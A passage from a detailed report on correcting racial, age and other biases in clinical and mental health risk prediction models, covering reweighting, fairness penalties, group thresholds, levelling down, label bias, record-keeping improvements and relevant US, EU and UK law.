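Take the earlier example in which the label is a diagnosis code. Clinicians have coded 160 of 1,000 patients in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B, or 13% overall:

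| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a code | 160 | 100 |
| Weight of each | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| Weighted total | 130 | 130 |
| Patients without a code | 840 | 900 |
| Weight of each | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Weighted total | 870 | 870 |

After weighting, the outcome is equally common in both groups, so the model no longer learns to give patients lower scores simply for belonging to group B. But weighting worsens calibration, and scores will tend to be too low in group A and too high in group B relative to the recorded rates. If group A really does have more need, the weights hide a true difference. Weighting also doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity, because the rest of the record may still be less informative for group B.

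Park and colleagues used reweighting in their model of postpartum depression among women on Medicaid. Reweighting reduced the bias between Black and White women's scores more than leaving race out did, according to the review *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*.

A more recent test, *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026), had mixed results. It predicted which patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days. It combined weights that adjusted only for each racial group's share of the data with variables marking which values were missing. The study isn't about mental health, but a mental health service could easily try the same combination.

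| | Hospital records, before and after | Synthetic insurance claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648, 0.640 | 0.798, 0.796 |
| Average squared error of the predicted risks | 0.231, 0.213 | 0.187, 0.183 |
| Largest difference between racial groups in the share flagged | 0.206, 0.124 | 0.693, 0.730 |
| Lowest group's sensitivity divided by the highest group's | 0.44, 0.29 | 0.66, 0.63 |

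After the correction, the model flagged racial groups in the hospital records at more similar rates, but its sensitivity differed more between groups. The increased difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap widely. The corrected model's calibration also varied a lot by race. Neither fairness measure improved in the second dataset, but that dataset contains synthetic claims, which are weak evidence about real patients.

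An earlier version of the manuscript reported that fairness and AUC improved together, but Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An could not reproduce that result when they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data.

### During training: a penalty for unequal sensitivity

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Developers can add a fairness penalty, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × |sensitivity in group A − sensitivity in group B|.

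The number λ sets how much extra error the developers will accept for a narrower gap. Sensitivity changes in jumps as patients cross the threshold, which makes it awkward to optimise, so algorithms often use a smoother substitute, such as the average score of patients with the outcome. Another version sets a maximum gap and increases λ during training while the gap exceeds that maximum.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the algorithm has three models to choose from, where the error is the share of patients whom the model classifies wrongly:

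| | Error | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.200 | 80% | 50% | 0.230 |
| Model 2 | 0.218 | 76% | 66% | 0.228 |
| Model 3 | 0.222 | 52% | 50% | 0.224 |

The algorithm will select model 3, which identifies no additional people in group B and misses many more in group A. Model 2 would have helped group B, but the formula favors a smaller gap regardless of how the model achieves it.

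*Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Predicting Recovery and Dropout in NHS Talking Therapies* (Shipman and Ushakova, 2026) reports the most relevant test of a penalty. NHS Talking Therapies provides psychological treatment for depression and anxiety in England. The study used the records of 33,341 patients discharged by a trust in north-west England between January 2024 and July 2025. Its models predicted who would drop out after the assessment, who would drop out before the fourth session, and who would recover. The inputs included demographic details, the referral route and patients' answers to each question on the PHQ-9.

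Without a penalty, sensitivity differed by more than 0.40 between age groups and more than 0.30 between ethnic groups. The penalty reduced the gaps by up to 84% for age, about 50% for gender and 40% for ethnicity. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, and the AUC range across outcomes went from 0.65–0.75 to 0.64–0.74.

These are large improvements, but if the ethnic gap started at 30 percentage points, a 40% cut would still leave a gap of about 18. The abstract gives the size of the gaps but not any group's sensitivity, so it is unclear whether the new model finds more of the patients the old one missed, like model 2, or mainly finds fewer of the others, like model 3.

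Equal sensitivity also means something different for each outcome. For dropout, the model finds the same share of future dropouts in every group. For recovery, it correctly predicts the same share of the people who get better in every group. A service looking for patients who need more help would care more about the people who don't recover, and the model could still wrongly predict recovery for a larger share of them in one group than in another.

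### After training: recalibration and group thresholds

A trust that buys its model from a company usually can't retrain it, but it may be able to change how it uses the scores. Recalibration compares the scores with what happened to patients. If 15% of the patients in group B with a score of 10% went on to have the outcome, their corrected score is 15%. A common method estimates two numbers, *a* and *b*, for each group:

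log odds of the corrected risk = *a* + *b* × log odds of the original risk.

Changing *a* moves all of a group's scores up or down, and changing *b* spreads them out or draws them together. As long as *b* is positive, patients stay in the same order within their group, and only their places relative to other groups change. Recalibration would therefore fix a model that took ten points off every score in one group. It would not fix the Birmingham crisis model's lower AUC for Black patients, because that model orders Black patients less accurately.

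A service can instead leave the scores alone and use a different threshold for each group. Suppose a threshold of 30% gives a sensitivity of 80% in group A but only 50% in group B, where 200 of 1,000 patients have the outcome. This is what happens as the service lowers group B's threshold:

| Threshold for group B | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
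|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 124 | 50% | 3% | 81% |
| 20% | 244 | 65% | 14% | 53% |
| 12% | 444 | 80% | 36% | 36% |

The first reduction adds 120 flags, and the model identifies 30 more people with the outcome. The second adds another 200 flags, and the model identifies another 30. Equal sensitivity is possible, but it would mean wrongly flagging more than a third of the people in group B without the outcome.

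If staff have no time for extra patients, each new flag in group B has to replace one in group A. The first swaps do little harm, because a patient with a 29% risk replaces one with a 31% risk. The harm grows as the thresholds move apart, and eventually a patient with a 15% risk might replace one with a 50% risk. A service could reasonably stop well before sensitivity is equal in the two groups.

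Group thresholds have practical problems too. Staff need to know each patient's group when they use the score, which is difficult when ethnicity is missing. Some methods reach exact equality by choosing at random between two thresholds, so two patients from the same group with the same score can get different decisions. A clinician would find that hard to justify to the patient who missed out.

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, studied video interviews, using facial expressions, voice, language and heart rate to identify people with mental health conditions. Using separate thresholds for each group brought the classifiers closer to equalised odds but lowered the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by 0.06 on average. The study had only 73 participants, 22 of them without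 a condition, so it provides little evidence about any particular group.

### Five corrections in four populations

An older comparison suggests that no method is best everywhere. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, used data on 911 young Americans from a study of child maltreatment, 4,184 students in Nice, 36,259 participants in an American health survey and 461,033 UK Biobank volunteers. They tried five corrections:

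- leaving out the characteristic in question, such as sex
- reweighting
- adjusting the other inputs until each had the same distribution in every group
- adjusting the scores to equalise false negative rates while keeping calibration
- lowering the threshold only for groups whose sensitivity was below that of the whole population

The researchers designed the last method themselves. They compared the corrections in 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and characteristic, using a score that combined accuracy and fairness but gave more weight to accuracy. Their own method came first in 18 combinations and reweighting in 12. The two methods that adjusted the inputs or the scores came first once each, and leaving out the characteristic never did. A different scoring formula or an independent team might produce a different order, but Park also found that leaving out the characteristic worked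 poorly.

Corrections narrowed some gaps without closing them. In the American survey, the model's sensitivity was 25 percentage points higher for people on low incomes than for people on high incomes. Reweighting, the best method in that case, reduced the difference to 9 points. In UK Biobank, sensitivity was lower for people who had not given their ethnicity than for any other ethnic category.

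Bias was hardest to correct in the model built on the smallest dataset. Its sensitivity was 41 points higher for young women than for young men, compared with gaps of 17 points in the American survey and 11 in UK Biobank, and every method of narrowing the gap noticeably reduced accuracy. Dang and colleagues think more participants and more inputs help reduce bias. This is plausible, though the datasets also differed in participants' ages and in how the researchers defined depression.

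Correcting for one characteristic often made the model less fair for another. A service that equalises sensitivity between men and women should then recheck its results by ethnicity and income.

Dang and colleagues recommend their threshold method for primary care, where a wrong flag usually leads only to further assessment. For specialist care they prefer reweighting or adjusting the inputs, which also reduced false positives in the better-served groups.

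### The same gap, closed in different ways

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, published enough detail to show who gains and who loses. They used 366,825 records of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States between 2015 and 2019, all for patients whose treatment plan included a medication such as methadone. The models predicted which patients would drop out early. These are the results for Black and White patients with gradient boosting, the most accurate of the four algorithms they tried:

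| Correction | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 79% | 30% | 57% | 62.6% |
| Reweighting | 60% | 61% | 34% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Limit on the gap during training | 75% | 76% | 50% | 54% | 63.4% |
| Group thresholds | 62% | 62% | 37% | 38% | 62.4% |

All three corrections almost eliminated the gap in sensitivity, and accuracy barely changed. But reweighting cut the model's sensitivity for Black patients from 79% to 61%. About 34,800 of the Black patients' treatment episodes ended in early dropout, so at these rates the reweighted model would miss roughly 6,300 more of them. It would also wrongly flag about 4,600 fewer of the 23,000 episodes that ended in other ways.

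Whether this is a good trade depends on what a flag leads to. If a flagged patient gets help with transport or a call from a counsellor, the original model gave Black patients more chances of support, and reweighting removes many of those chances. If a flag leads to closer supervision of doses, Black patients may be better off with fewer wrong flags.

Limiting the gap during training only slightly reduced the model's sensitivity for Black patients and greatly increased it for White patients, but the model flagged far more people as a result. The share of White patients flagged would rise from about 44% to 63%, and few clinics could give that many people extra attention.

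The study also makes a rare direct comparison of the same model with and without race. Leaving race out lowered the AUC only from 0.689 to 0.688 but narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 27 percentage points to 16. Race therefore added almost nothing to accuracy and a good deal to the gap, though the other inputs still produced much of the gap without it.

Sometimes a correction raised both groups' false positive rates. When Wang and colleagues predicted who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, using a separate threshold for each group raised the random forest's false positive rate from 11% to 40% for White patients and from 25% to 42% for Black patients. The gap shrank from 14 points to 1. Sensitivity also rose for both groups, as it would have if the researchers had lowered the threshold for everyone.

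### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why so many corrections end in levelling down. A requirement for equal sensitivity doesn't specify how high sensitivity should be, so a model that flags nobody satisfies it, as does one that flags everybody. Developers therefore choose the most accurate model among those whose sensitivity is close enough to equal across groups. They lose the least accuracy by changing the decisions the model is least sure about in both groups, so they flag some patients in the worse-served group whom the model had narrowly rated low-risk and stop flagging some in the better-served group whom it had narrowly flagged.

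One example is a lung cancer model that misses cancer more often in Black patients than in White patients. Developers could first flag more of the Black patients the model is uncertain about, which would find more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. They could then close the rest of the gap by removing flags from White patients. This second step makes the model look fairer, but the model then misses cancer in more White patients, and no Black patient benefits.

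Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the standard examples supplied with two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, the software narrowed the gap partly by making results worse for the better-off group.

Other studies have found more extreme cases. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), adjusting thresholds for equalised odds reduced overall accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, with similar losses in every subgroup. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections to a system that identifies students who may need support. One method, which aimed to flag half of each group, reduced sensitivity from 97% to 59% for women and from 98% to 50% for international students.

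The objection to levelling down is strongest when the losses help nobody, as in the cancer example. It is weaker when a service has a fixed number of places, because giving a place to someone in group B may mean taking one from someone in group A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these unavoidable losses from the ones that a fairness method adds. A mental health trust with 25 names on each list will always have some unavoidable losses, but it has no reason to accept the added ones.

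To detect levelling down, a service needs each group's sensitivity and false positive rate before and after the correction, along with the number of patients flagged. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) also advises researchers to report average performance and each group's results as well as the gap between groups. The comparison should use the same number of flags before and after, because lowering the threshold flags more patients and can raise sensitivity even if the model is no better.

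*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which no group may do worse than it did under the original model. The test works well when a service can add places. If the number of places is fixed, it would rule out nearly every correction that only moves places from one group to another, including some that most people would consider fair.

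Another option is to set a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend this, and *OxonFair* (2024), a free software toolkit, can require, for example, a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group. A model with sensitivities of 80% and 50% would then have to improve for the second group but would not need to get worse for the first, though the service would still have to pay for the extra flags.

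### Equal performance on the wrong outcome

All these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth, both to correct the model and to check whether the correction worked. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their depression labels may contain errors but do not study the problem. In Wang and colleagues' data, patients who were jailed or expelled from the clinic for breaking its rules counted as not having dropped out. If a model flagged one of these patients as likely to drop out, the flag would count as a false positive, even though the patient had lost treatment.

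*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a formula for the resulting error. If the records include the outcome for everyone who has it and whom the model flags, but miss some of the people it doesn't flag, then

measured sensitivity = true sensitivity × (people with the outcome ÷ people with a recorded outcome).

In the two-group example, where 200 people in each group are in need, the multiplier is 1.25 for group A (200 ÷ 160) and 2 for group B (200 ÷ 100). If a correction brings measured sensitivity to 60% in both groups, true sensitivity, the quantity that should be equal, is still 48% in group A and 30% in group B.

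Patients with a recorded diagnosis usually have more contact with services, and more contact also tends to raise their scores. The model's sensitivity will therefore be higher among recorded cases than among unrecorded ones. If the recorded cases were a random sample of all the cases in each group, sensitivity among them would be about the same as among everyone in need.

Closing the measured gap can even widen the true one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests on images for which the researchers knew the correct labels and deliberately corrupted some of them. As they corrupted more labels in one test, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. A mental health service would see only the measured gap, because it wouldn't know the correct labels.

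A model can plausibly overcome some bad labels by learning from patients whose labels are right. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a medical imaging test in which researchers relabelled a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy. When the model could not easily tell the groups apart, it lost no significant accuracy, because it learned what illness looked like from the other group and applied that to everyone. When it could tell them apart, accuracy fell more for the relabelled group.

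This supports leaving race out when a group's diagnoses are incomplete, provided that the other inputs don't reveal race and the undiagnosed patients' records contain signs of illness. An X-ray shows a diseased lung whether or not a doctor has noticed it, but a GP's record doesn't show depression that nobody asked about.

Collecting more records of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrongly labelling a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative reduced fairness considerably more than having too few people from that group in the data. If a label misses half the illness among Black patients, doubling their number in the training data leaves the larger problem uncorrected.

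Reweighting cannot supply the missing diagnoses either. In the example at the start of this section, the 100 people in group B with an unrecorded need are each labelled healthy, with a weight of 0.97. Giving more weight to the 100 people whose need is recorded doesn't correct those labels, and it makes the model rely more heavily on the kind of patient clinicians already recognise.

A lower threshold doesn't help much when the uncoded patients' records all look the same. To raise true sensitivity in group B from 50% to 80%, staff would have to contact 540 randomly chosen patients out of the 900 uncoded ones to find 60 who need care.

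## What can health services do, and what must they do?

Adjusting a model can't add a diagnosis that nobody made, so a service that wants a fairer ranking also has to improve its records. Few of the well-known ways to do this have good evidence that they change what staff record, and even fewer have good evidence that they change who gets care.

### Asking everyone the same questions

Universal screening is the obvious place to start. It can reach the groups whose illness doctors tend to miss, because it doesn't depend on a patient volunteering symptoms or a clinician suspecting them. But screening doesn't necessarily lead to a diagnosis, as the Indiana maternity records showed. A service that screens should therefore give the model the questionnaire score instead of waiting for a diagnosis, and should offer an assessment to everyone who scores high.

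Clinicians may also fail to follow a policy of asking everyone. GGzE, a mental health institution in the southern Netherlands with about 17,000 patients a year, requires its clinicians to complete a suicide questionnaire with each patient at least once a year. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) follows a team building a model there. The team found a recent questionnaire in only 21.95% of cases. Clinicians suspected that their colleagues often completed it only when they were already worried about someone. A recent questionnaire was missing more often for patients under 18 than for older patients, although the two groups had similar rates of suicide incidents. A model that relied on the questionnaire could have learned to treat a missing one as a sign of low risk, and would then have ranked many young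 patients too low.

Interpreters and translated forms should help people who cannot answer in the local language, but there is little evidence that they improve records. A year after the Midwestern maternity system added Spanish to its online portal, women who preferred Spanish were still less likely to have a screen than English speakers. A translated form doesn't help a woman who never opens the portal, and it is of limited use if she reports symptoms but then sees a clinician without an interpreter.

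Screening more people also produces more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, and a questionnaire flags 80 of them and 15% of the other 900. Of the 215 people who screen positive, 135 are not depressed. If staff record all 215 as cases of depression, they will correct some missed diagnoses but add 135 false ones.

### Linking and correcting records

Health services can link records without patients having to do anything, and this may most help groups whose diagnoses are most often missing from records. For example, if the South London mental health trust shared its diagnoses with general hospitals, Black patients would gain more than White patients, because the hospitals were missing more of Black patients' diagnoses. Sharing diagnoses would not help people who had never reached the trust, and it would copy any wrong diagnoses into hospital records.

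Linkage can improve the label too, as the Tribe's own data on suicide deaths probably did in the Indian Health Service study.

Services can also ask patients directly for their ethnicity, language and other details. Under GGzE's protocol, staff should record ethnicity, but it was missing so often that the team dropped it as a predictor. The same gaps would make it hard to audit the model by ethnic group. Recording "declined to answer" separately from "not asked" would help, since staff can fix only the second.

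Patients who can see their records can point out mistakes. A new American privacy rule gives providers 15 days to respond to a request for access and makes transfers to personal health apps free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). American patients can already ask for an amendment, but a provider may refuse if it considers the entry accurate. UK law gives patients a similar right to have inaccurate data corrected.

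Patients' corrections to their records may do little for a model that reads free text, because staff often add the correction and leave the original wording in place. Patients are most likely to ask for a correction if they read the language well, use the portal and feel able to challenge a doctor, so the records that are already best might improve most. No one seems to have tested whether patients' corrections make a risk model fairer.

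A fuller record can also harm the patient. An entry about suicidal thoughts might lead to a helpful phone call this year and raise the patient's aggression score on a ward the next. The American privacy rule also covers disclosures to social services, which could fill gaps in what clinicians know but would let more people see a psychiatric history. Patients who fear detention or losing their children may say less as a result, and the groups with most reason to distrust services would then have the least complete records. A service can reduce this risk by telling patients how it will use their answers and by keeping answers given for outreach out of models that predict aggression.

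### Building a suicide model in Eindhoven

The GGzE project shows that many of these problems appear before a model scores anyone. The team used records from 5,044 patients, covering the end of 2015 to August 2021. It designed the model to predict whether people in hospital with severe mental illness would have a suicide incident within one month. An incident could be a death, an attempt with some intention to die, or life-threatening self-harm or risky behaviour.

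Even counting the incidents was difficult. Staff were supposed to enter each one in a reporting system, but the medical director's office kept its own list of only severe cases, so the totals differed. The team chose the broader count, which gave the model more examples to learn from. Clinicians thought even this number was too low. Some staff may not have followed the protocol, or may have found the subject too sensitive to report.

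In milder cases, staff may also have been unsure whether the patient had meant to die. A missing label may therefore reflect a case on which two careful psychiatrists would disagree, rather than a forgotten form, and no change to the record system will settle that disagreement.

The team next searched clinicians' daily notes for unreported incidents. The software found many notes about suicidality but could not pinpoint the incidents. Denials such as "not feeling suicidal", indirect wording and a daily template question about suicidality all caused errors. Labelling a small dataset by hand took three days, which was too slow to repeat whenever the model needed retraining. A large language model might do better now, since LLaMA recognised self-harm well in the Californian emergency notes.

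Measuring the tone of the notes was more successful. Notes about patients who had a suicide incident were more negative than notes about other patients, especially in the most recent entries. The team treated tone as a measure of the patient's mood, but clinicians wrote the notes. If clinicians write more negatively about some groups, as several American studies have found, the tone measure could carry that difference into the score. Hummel and colleagues describe no check for this.

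Other inputs were even rougher. The team estimated a patient's social network from the contacts in the record, and the quality of the therapeutic relationship from the number of main practitioners during a hospital stay, knowing that both were imperfect substitutes. A patient whose relatives live abroad, or whom nobody asked about friends, would look isolated.

The project led to several changes in how GGzE documents care:

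- The team proposed a tick box for suicide incidents in the institution's next record system.
- It helped design a digital replacement for the questionnaire, which links the answers to treatment advice and copies them into the record automatically.
- It told the child and youth department about its missing questionnaires.
- Managers took a more active part in making sure that staff completed suicide-related information.

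Hummel and colleagues recommend that other institutions decide how to define and record important facts before building a model, and that they involve clinicians from the start. They also want clinicians to see data entry as more than an administrative chore. The digital questionnaire seems the most promising of these ideas, because it saves clinicians time and gives them something useful in return.

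There are no figures yet on whether recording improved. The study covers a single case, and two of its four researchers work at GGzE. The researchers learned what clinicians thought mainly through the development team. The model is not in use. GGzE plans to retrain it on data from the new record system and then run a small pilot. Retraining will be essential because a tick box could easily raise the number of recorded incidents while the real number stays the same.

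### Safeguards once a model is in use

One decision at GGzE is worth copying elsewhere. The suicide questionnaire takes a long time to complete, so one proposal was to use the model to pick out high-risk patients and give the questionnaire only to them. Clinical experts, including the medical director, rejected this. They agreed instead that the system would prompt staff to complete a questionnaire if the tone of a patient's notes worsened and there was no recent one.

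Under the first plan, a patient with a wrongly low score would have lost the assessment that could have exposed the mistake. The second plan avoids this because a score can add an assessment but never remove one. By that standard, Mersey Care's practice of moving some patients out of specialist teams is harder to defend, unless a clinician assesses each patient first. GGzE has not yet tested its prompt on patients.

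A service should also keep a route to care that doesn't depend on the score, such as referral by a GP, a relative or the patient. This may catch fewer people than hoped. In the Indian Health Service study, following up everyone who screened positive, in addition to patients in the top quarter of scores, barely raised sensitivity, probably in part because the model already used earlier screening results. Self-referral relies on people asking for help, which many older people in England seem not to do.

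Reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients is the only safeguard that directly shows whom the model misses. At the Birmingham model's published threshold, about 2% of unflagged scores (17 of every 833) would precede a crisis, so staff who reviewed 50 of these patients would find about one who would have a crisis within four weeks. This is an inefficient way to prevent crises but a much better way to measure errors, particularly if staff interview the patients, because interviews would also find people who need care but never reach crisis services. The Birmingham trial did not include such a review.

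Nearly every service says that its staff can override the model, but the evidence on whether this corrects unfairness is discouraging. Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied undid very little of the cost algorithm's racial bias, and nurses in Toronto who saw no scores made errors similar to the aggression model's. Hummel and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust a tool over their own judgement, or ignore contrary information when the tool agrees with them. Staff who work from a list of 25 names also have no occasion to override the score of a patient who isn't on it.

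Monitoring by group has had some testing, but on synthetic data, where alarms depended heavily on chance. A rule for suspending the model would face the same difficulty. Suppose a trust decides to stop using its model if measured sensitivity in any group falls below 50%, and the true figure for one group is 60%:

| Cases in the group at each check | Chance of a false suspension at one check | Chance over four checks |
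|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 34% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% |

With 30 cases per check, the trust would have a one in three chance of suspending an acceptable model within a year. It could instead treat a low figure as a reason for a full audit, and suspend the model only if the audit confirms the problem. A change of record system, like GGzE's, is a good reason to pause a model, even without statistical evidence, until someone has checked its scores on the new data. The rule should also specify who decides and how staff will choose patients while the model is out of use. No service described here has published a test of such a rule.

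### American law: a duty to look, and less to look at

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that the term covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, but only when they inform clinical decisions that affect care. A model that ranks patients for outreach would normally count, but one that only plans staff rotas probably would not.

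Since May 2025, hospitals and clinics have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of the six characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This applies regardless of who built the tool. A hospital with a suicide model that uses race, as Coley's did, would have to make reasonable efforts to reduce that risk.

The duty to search does not cover tools that use none of the six characteristics, even though such tools can discriminate through other inputs. This gap may be small in practice, because most risk models use age or sex. The more serious weakness is that the rule doesn't specify how hospitals should look for discrimination. It sets no fairness criterion and does not require hospitals to compare sensitivity between groups, check the label or publish their results.

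In October 2025 a federal court struck down the 2024 rule's gender identity provisions in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, and HHS (2026) confirmed the following June that the rest of the rule remains in force. The ban therefore still applies to decision tools that discriminate by race or sex, but transgender patients have less protection because HHS will not enforce the gender identity provisions.

It is uncertain how actively HHS will enforce the rest. Around the time the duty began, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and was undergoing a large reorganisation. In May 2026, HHS announced a restructuring of the responsible office, its Office for Civil Rights.

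A second set of federal rules was meant to give hospitals information about the tools they buy. The rules apply to developers of certified record software, which hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a developer that offers a predictive tool within such software has had to give users 31 facts about it, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the change, lists the tool's intended population, known limits, training data and performance among these facts. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from a health technology association, the facts include whether the tool uses specific demographic data, which a hospital needs to know to comply with Section 1557.

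HHS has now decided to abolish both requirements. Its technology office, ONC, first proposed to remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software and to "fully remove" the model cards. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes only 14 criteria, but Pennic's account of the rule confirms that it still removes the model cards. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few parts that take effect on 1 January, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. From January, hospitals will still have to find out which of their tools use race or sex, but certification will no longer require software companies to tell them.

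ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that dropping burdensome requirements will leave developers more time for what healthcare providers need. When it proposed the change, it also said there was "no publicly available evidence" that the disclosures had improved care, as quoted in Healthcare Dive. This lack of public evidence is only weak evidence against the disclosures, because the requirement was less than a year old at the time and developers had to inform their users, not the public.

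Even with the model cards, hospitals still needed their own audits. The cards described the developer's tests, which may reveal little about the patients a particular hospital misses at its own threshold. The rule also did not cover models that a hospital built for itself. A hospital that wants the same information in 2027 can require it in the purchase contract, along with access to the scores and outcomes it needs for its own audit. Large hospital groups will find this easier to negotiate than small clinics will.

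### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts more of the burden on developers. It classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Under EU device law, most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs such approval. A tool that only helps a manager balance caseloads might fall outside both categories.

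Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. A health service that uses such a system must assign competent staff to oversee it and must monitor how it works. If the service has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. Public bodies must also assess how an emergency triage system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

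The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The Act does not set a maximum gap in sensitivity between groups. A developer could examine its data for bias and still overlook a label that misses half of one group's illness, because the Act does not specifically require interviews with patients who have no diagnosis.

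In Britain, the main duty falls on the health service. Under the Equality Act 2010, NHS trusts and other public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity between people who differ in characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the same duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not release the police from their own duty.

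A trust that buys a risk tool may likewise breach its equality duty if it has never asked how accurate the tool is for Black patients, or has accepted the supplier's refusal to say. But the duty is to consider equality properly, not to achieve equal results, so a trust could find a gap in accuracy, weigh it up and lawfully keep using the tool. No regulator routinely checks trusts' equality assessments, and patients are unlikely to bring a case over a ranking they have never heard of. Housing and language are also not protected characteristics in themselves, although language is often closely tied to race.

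Under UK medical device rules, a manufacturer that intends its software for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting illness, must show that the product is safe and performs as claimed, and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Manufacturers can often declare for themselves that lower-risk software complies. Since June 2025, they have also had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. These reports are a poor way to detect unequal ranking, because when a model gives a depressed woman a low score and nobody calls her, neither she nor the trust is likely to know there was anything to report.
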